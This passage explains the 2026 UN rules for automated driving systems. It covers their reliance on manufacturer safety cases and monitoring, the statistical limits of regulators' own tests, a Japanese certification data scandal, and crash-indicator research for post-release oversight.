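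The UN rules therefore rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in a report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, whose group contributed research to the rules, calls this a departure from traditional vehicle regulation. Industry associations welcomed the flexibility. With a safety case, a manufacturer can address a new kind of sensor or an unusual ODD without waiting years for regulators to write a test, and it must justify its choice of tests.

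This approach makes regulators more dependent on the manufacturer, which defines the ODD, sets the coverage target, runs most of the tests and writes the safety argument. Assessors need to understand DNNs, statistics and simulation well enough to notice what is missing. SMIRK's safety case recorded a pass against the wrong limit even though independent engineers had run the tests. Mutual recognition makes a weak assessment more serious, because it can put the same car on the roads of other countries.

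Authorities can run or demand their own tests, but these are better at exposing gross errors than at confirming low failure rates. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car fails to stop in 0.5% of pedestrian encounters, but the true figure is 5%. The car would still have a 36% chance of passing all of an assessor's 20 independent tests. Surprise tests in conditions the safety case covers thinly would probably reveal more than randomly chosen ones.

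Fixed tests also require regulators to trust manufacturers. In 2024, Japanese authorities found that several carmakers had submitted improper data for conventional certification tests. Japan began testing samples of production vehicles in April 2026. The strongest arrangement probably combines fixed tests for hazards that regulators can specify, such as a pedestrian crossing in the dark, with a safety case for everything else.

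Monitoring after release gives regulators a further check on the manufacturer's claims. The European Commission has used data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to study warning signs that could reveal a rising risk before people are hurt. An indicator based on the distance to other road users ranked a crash as more dangerous than normal driving about 88% of the time, and one based on time to collision about 83%. For an ADS, such indicators would also need data from outside the DNN under assessment, to include near misses with people the DNN never detected.

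The international motoring federation FIA regards the new rules as a beginning. In its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), advocacy director Stefano Ammirati argues that the true test will be operational experience and that regulators should revise the framework as evidence comes in.
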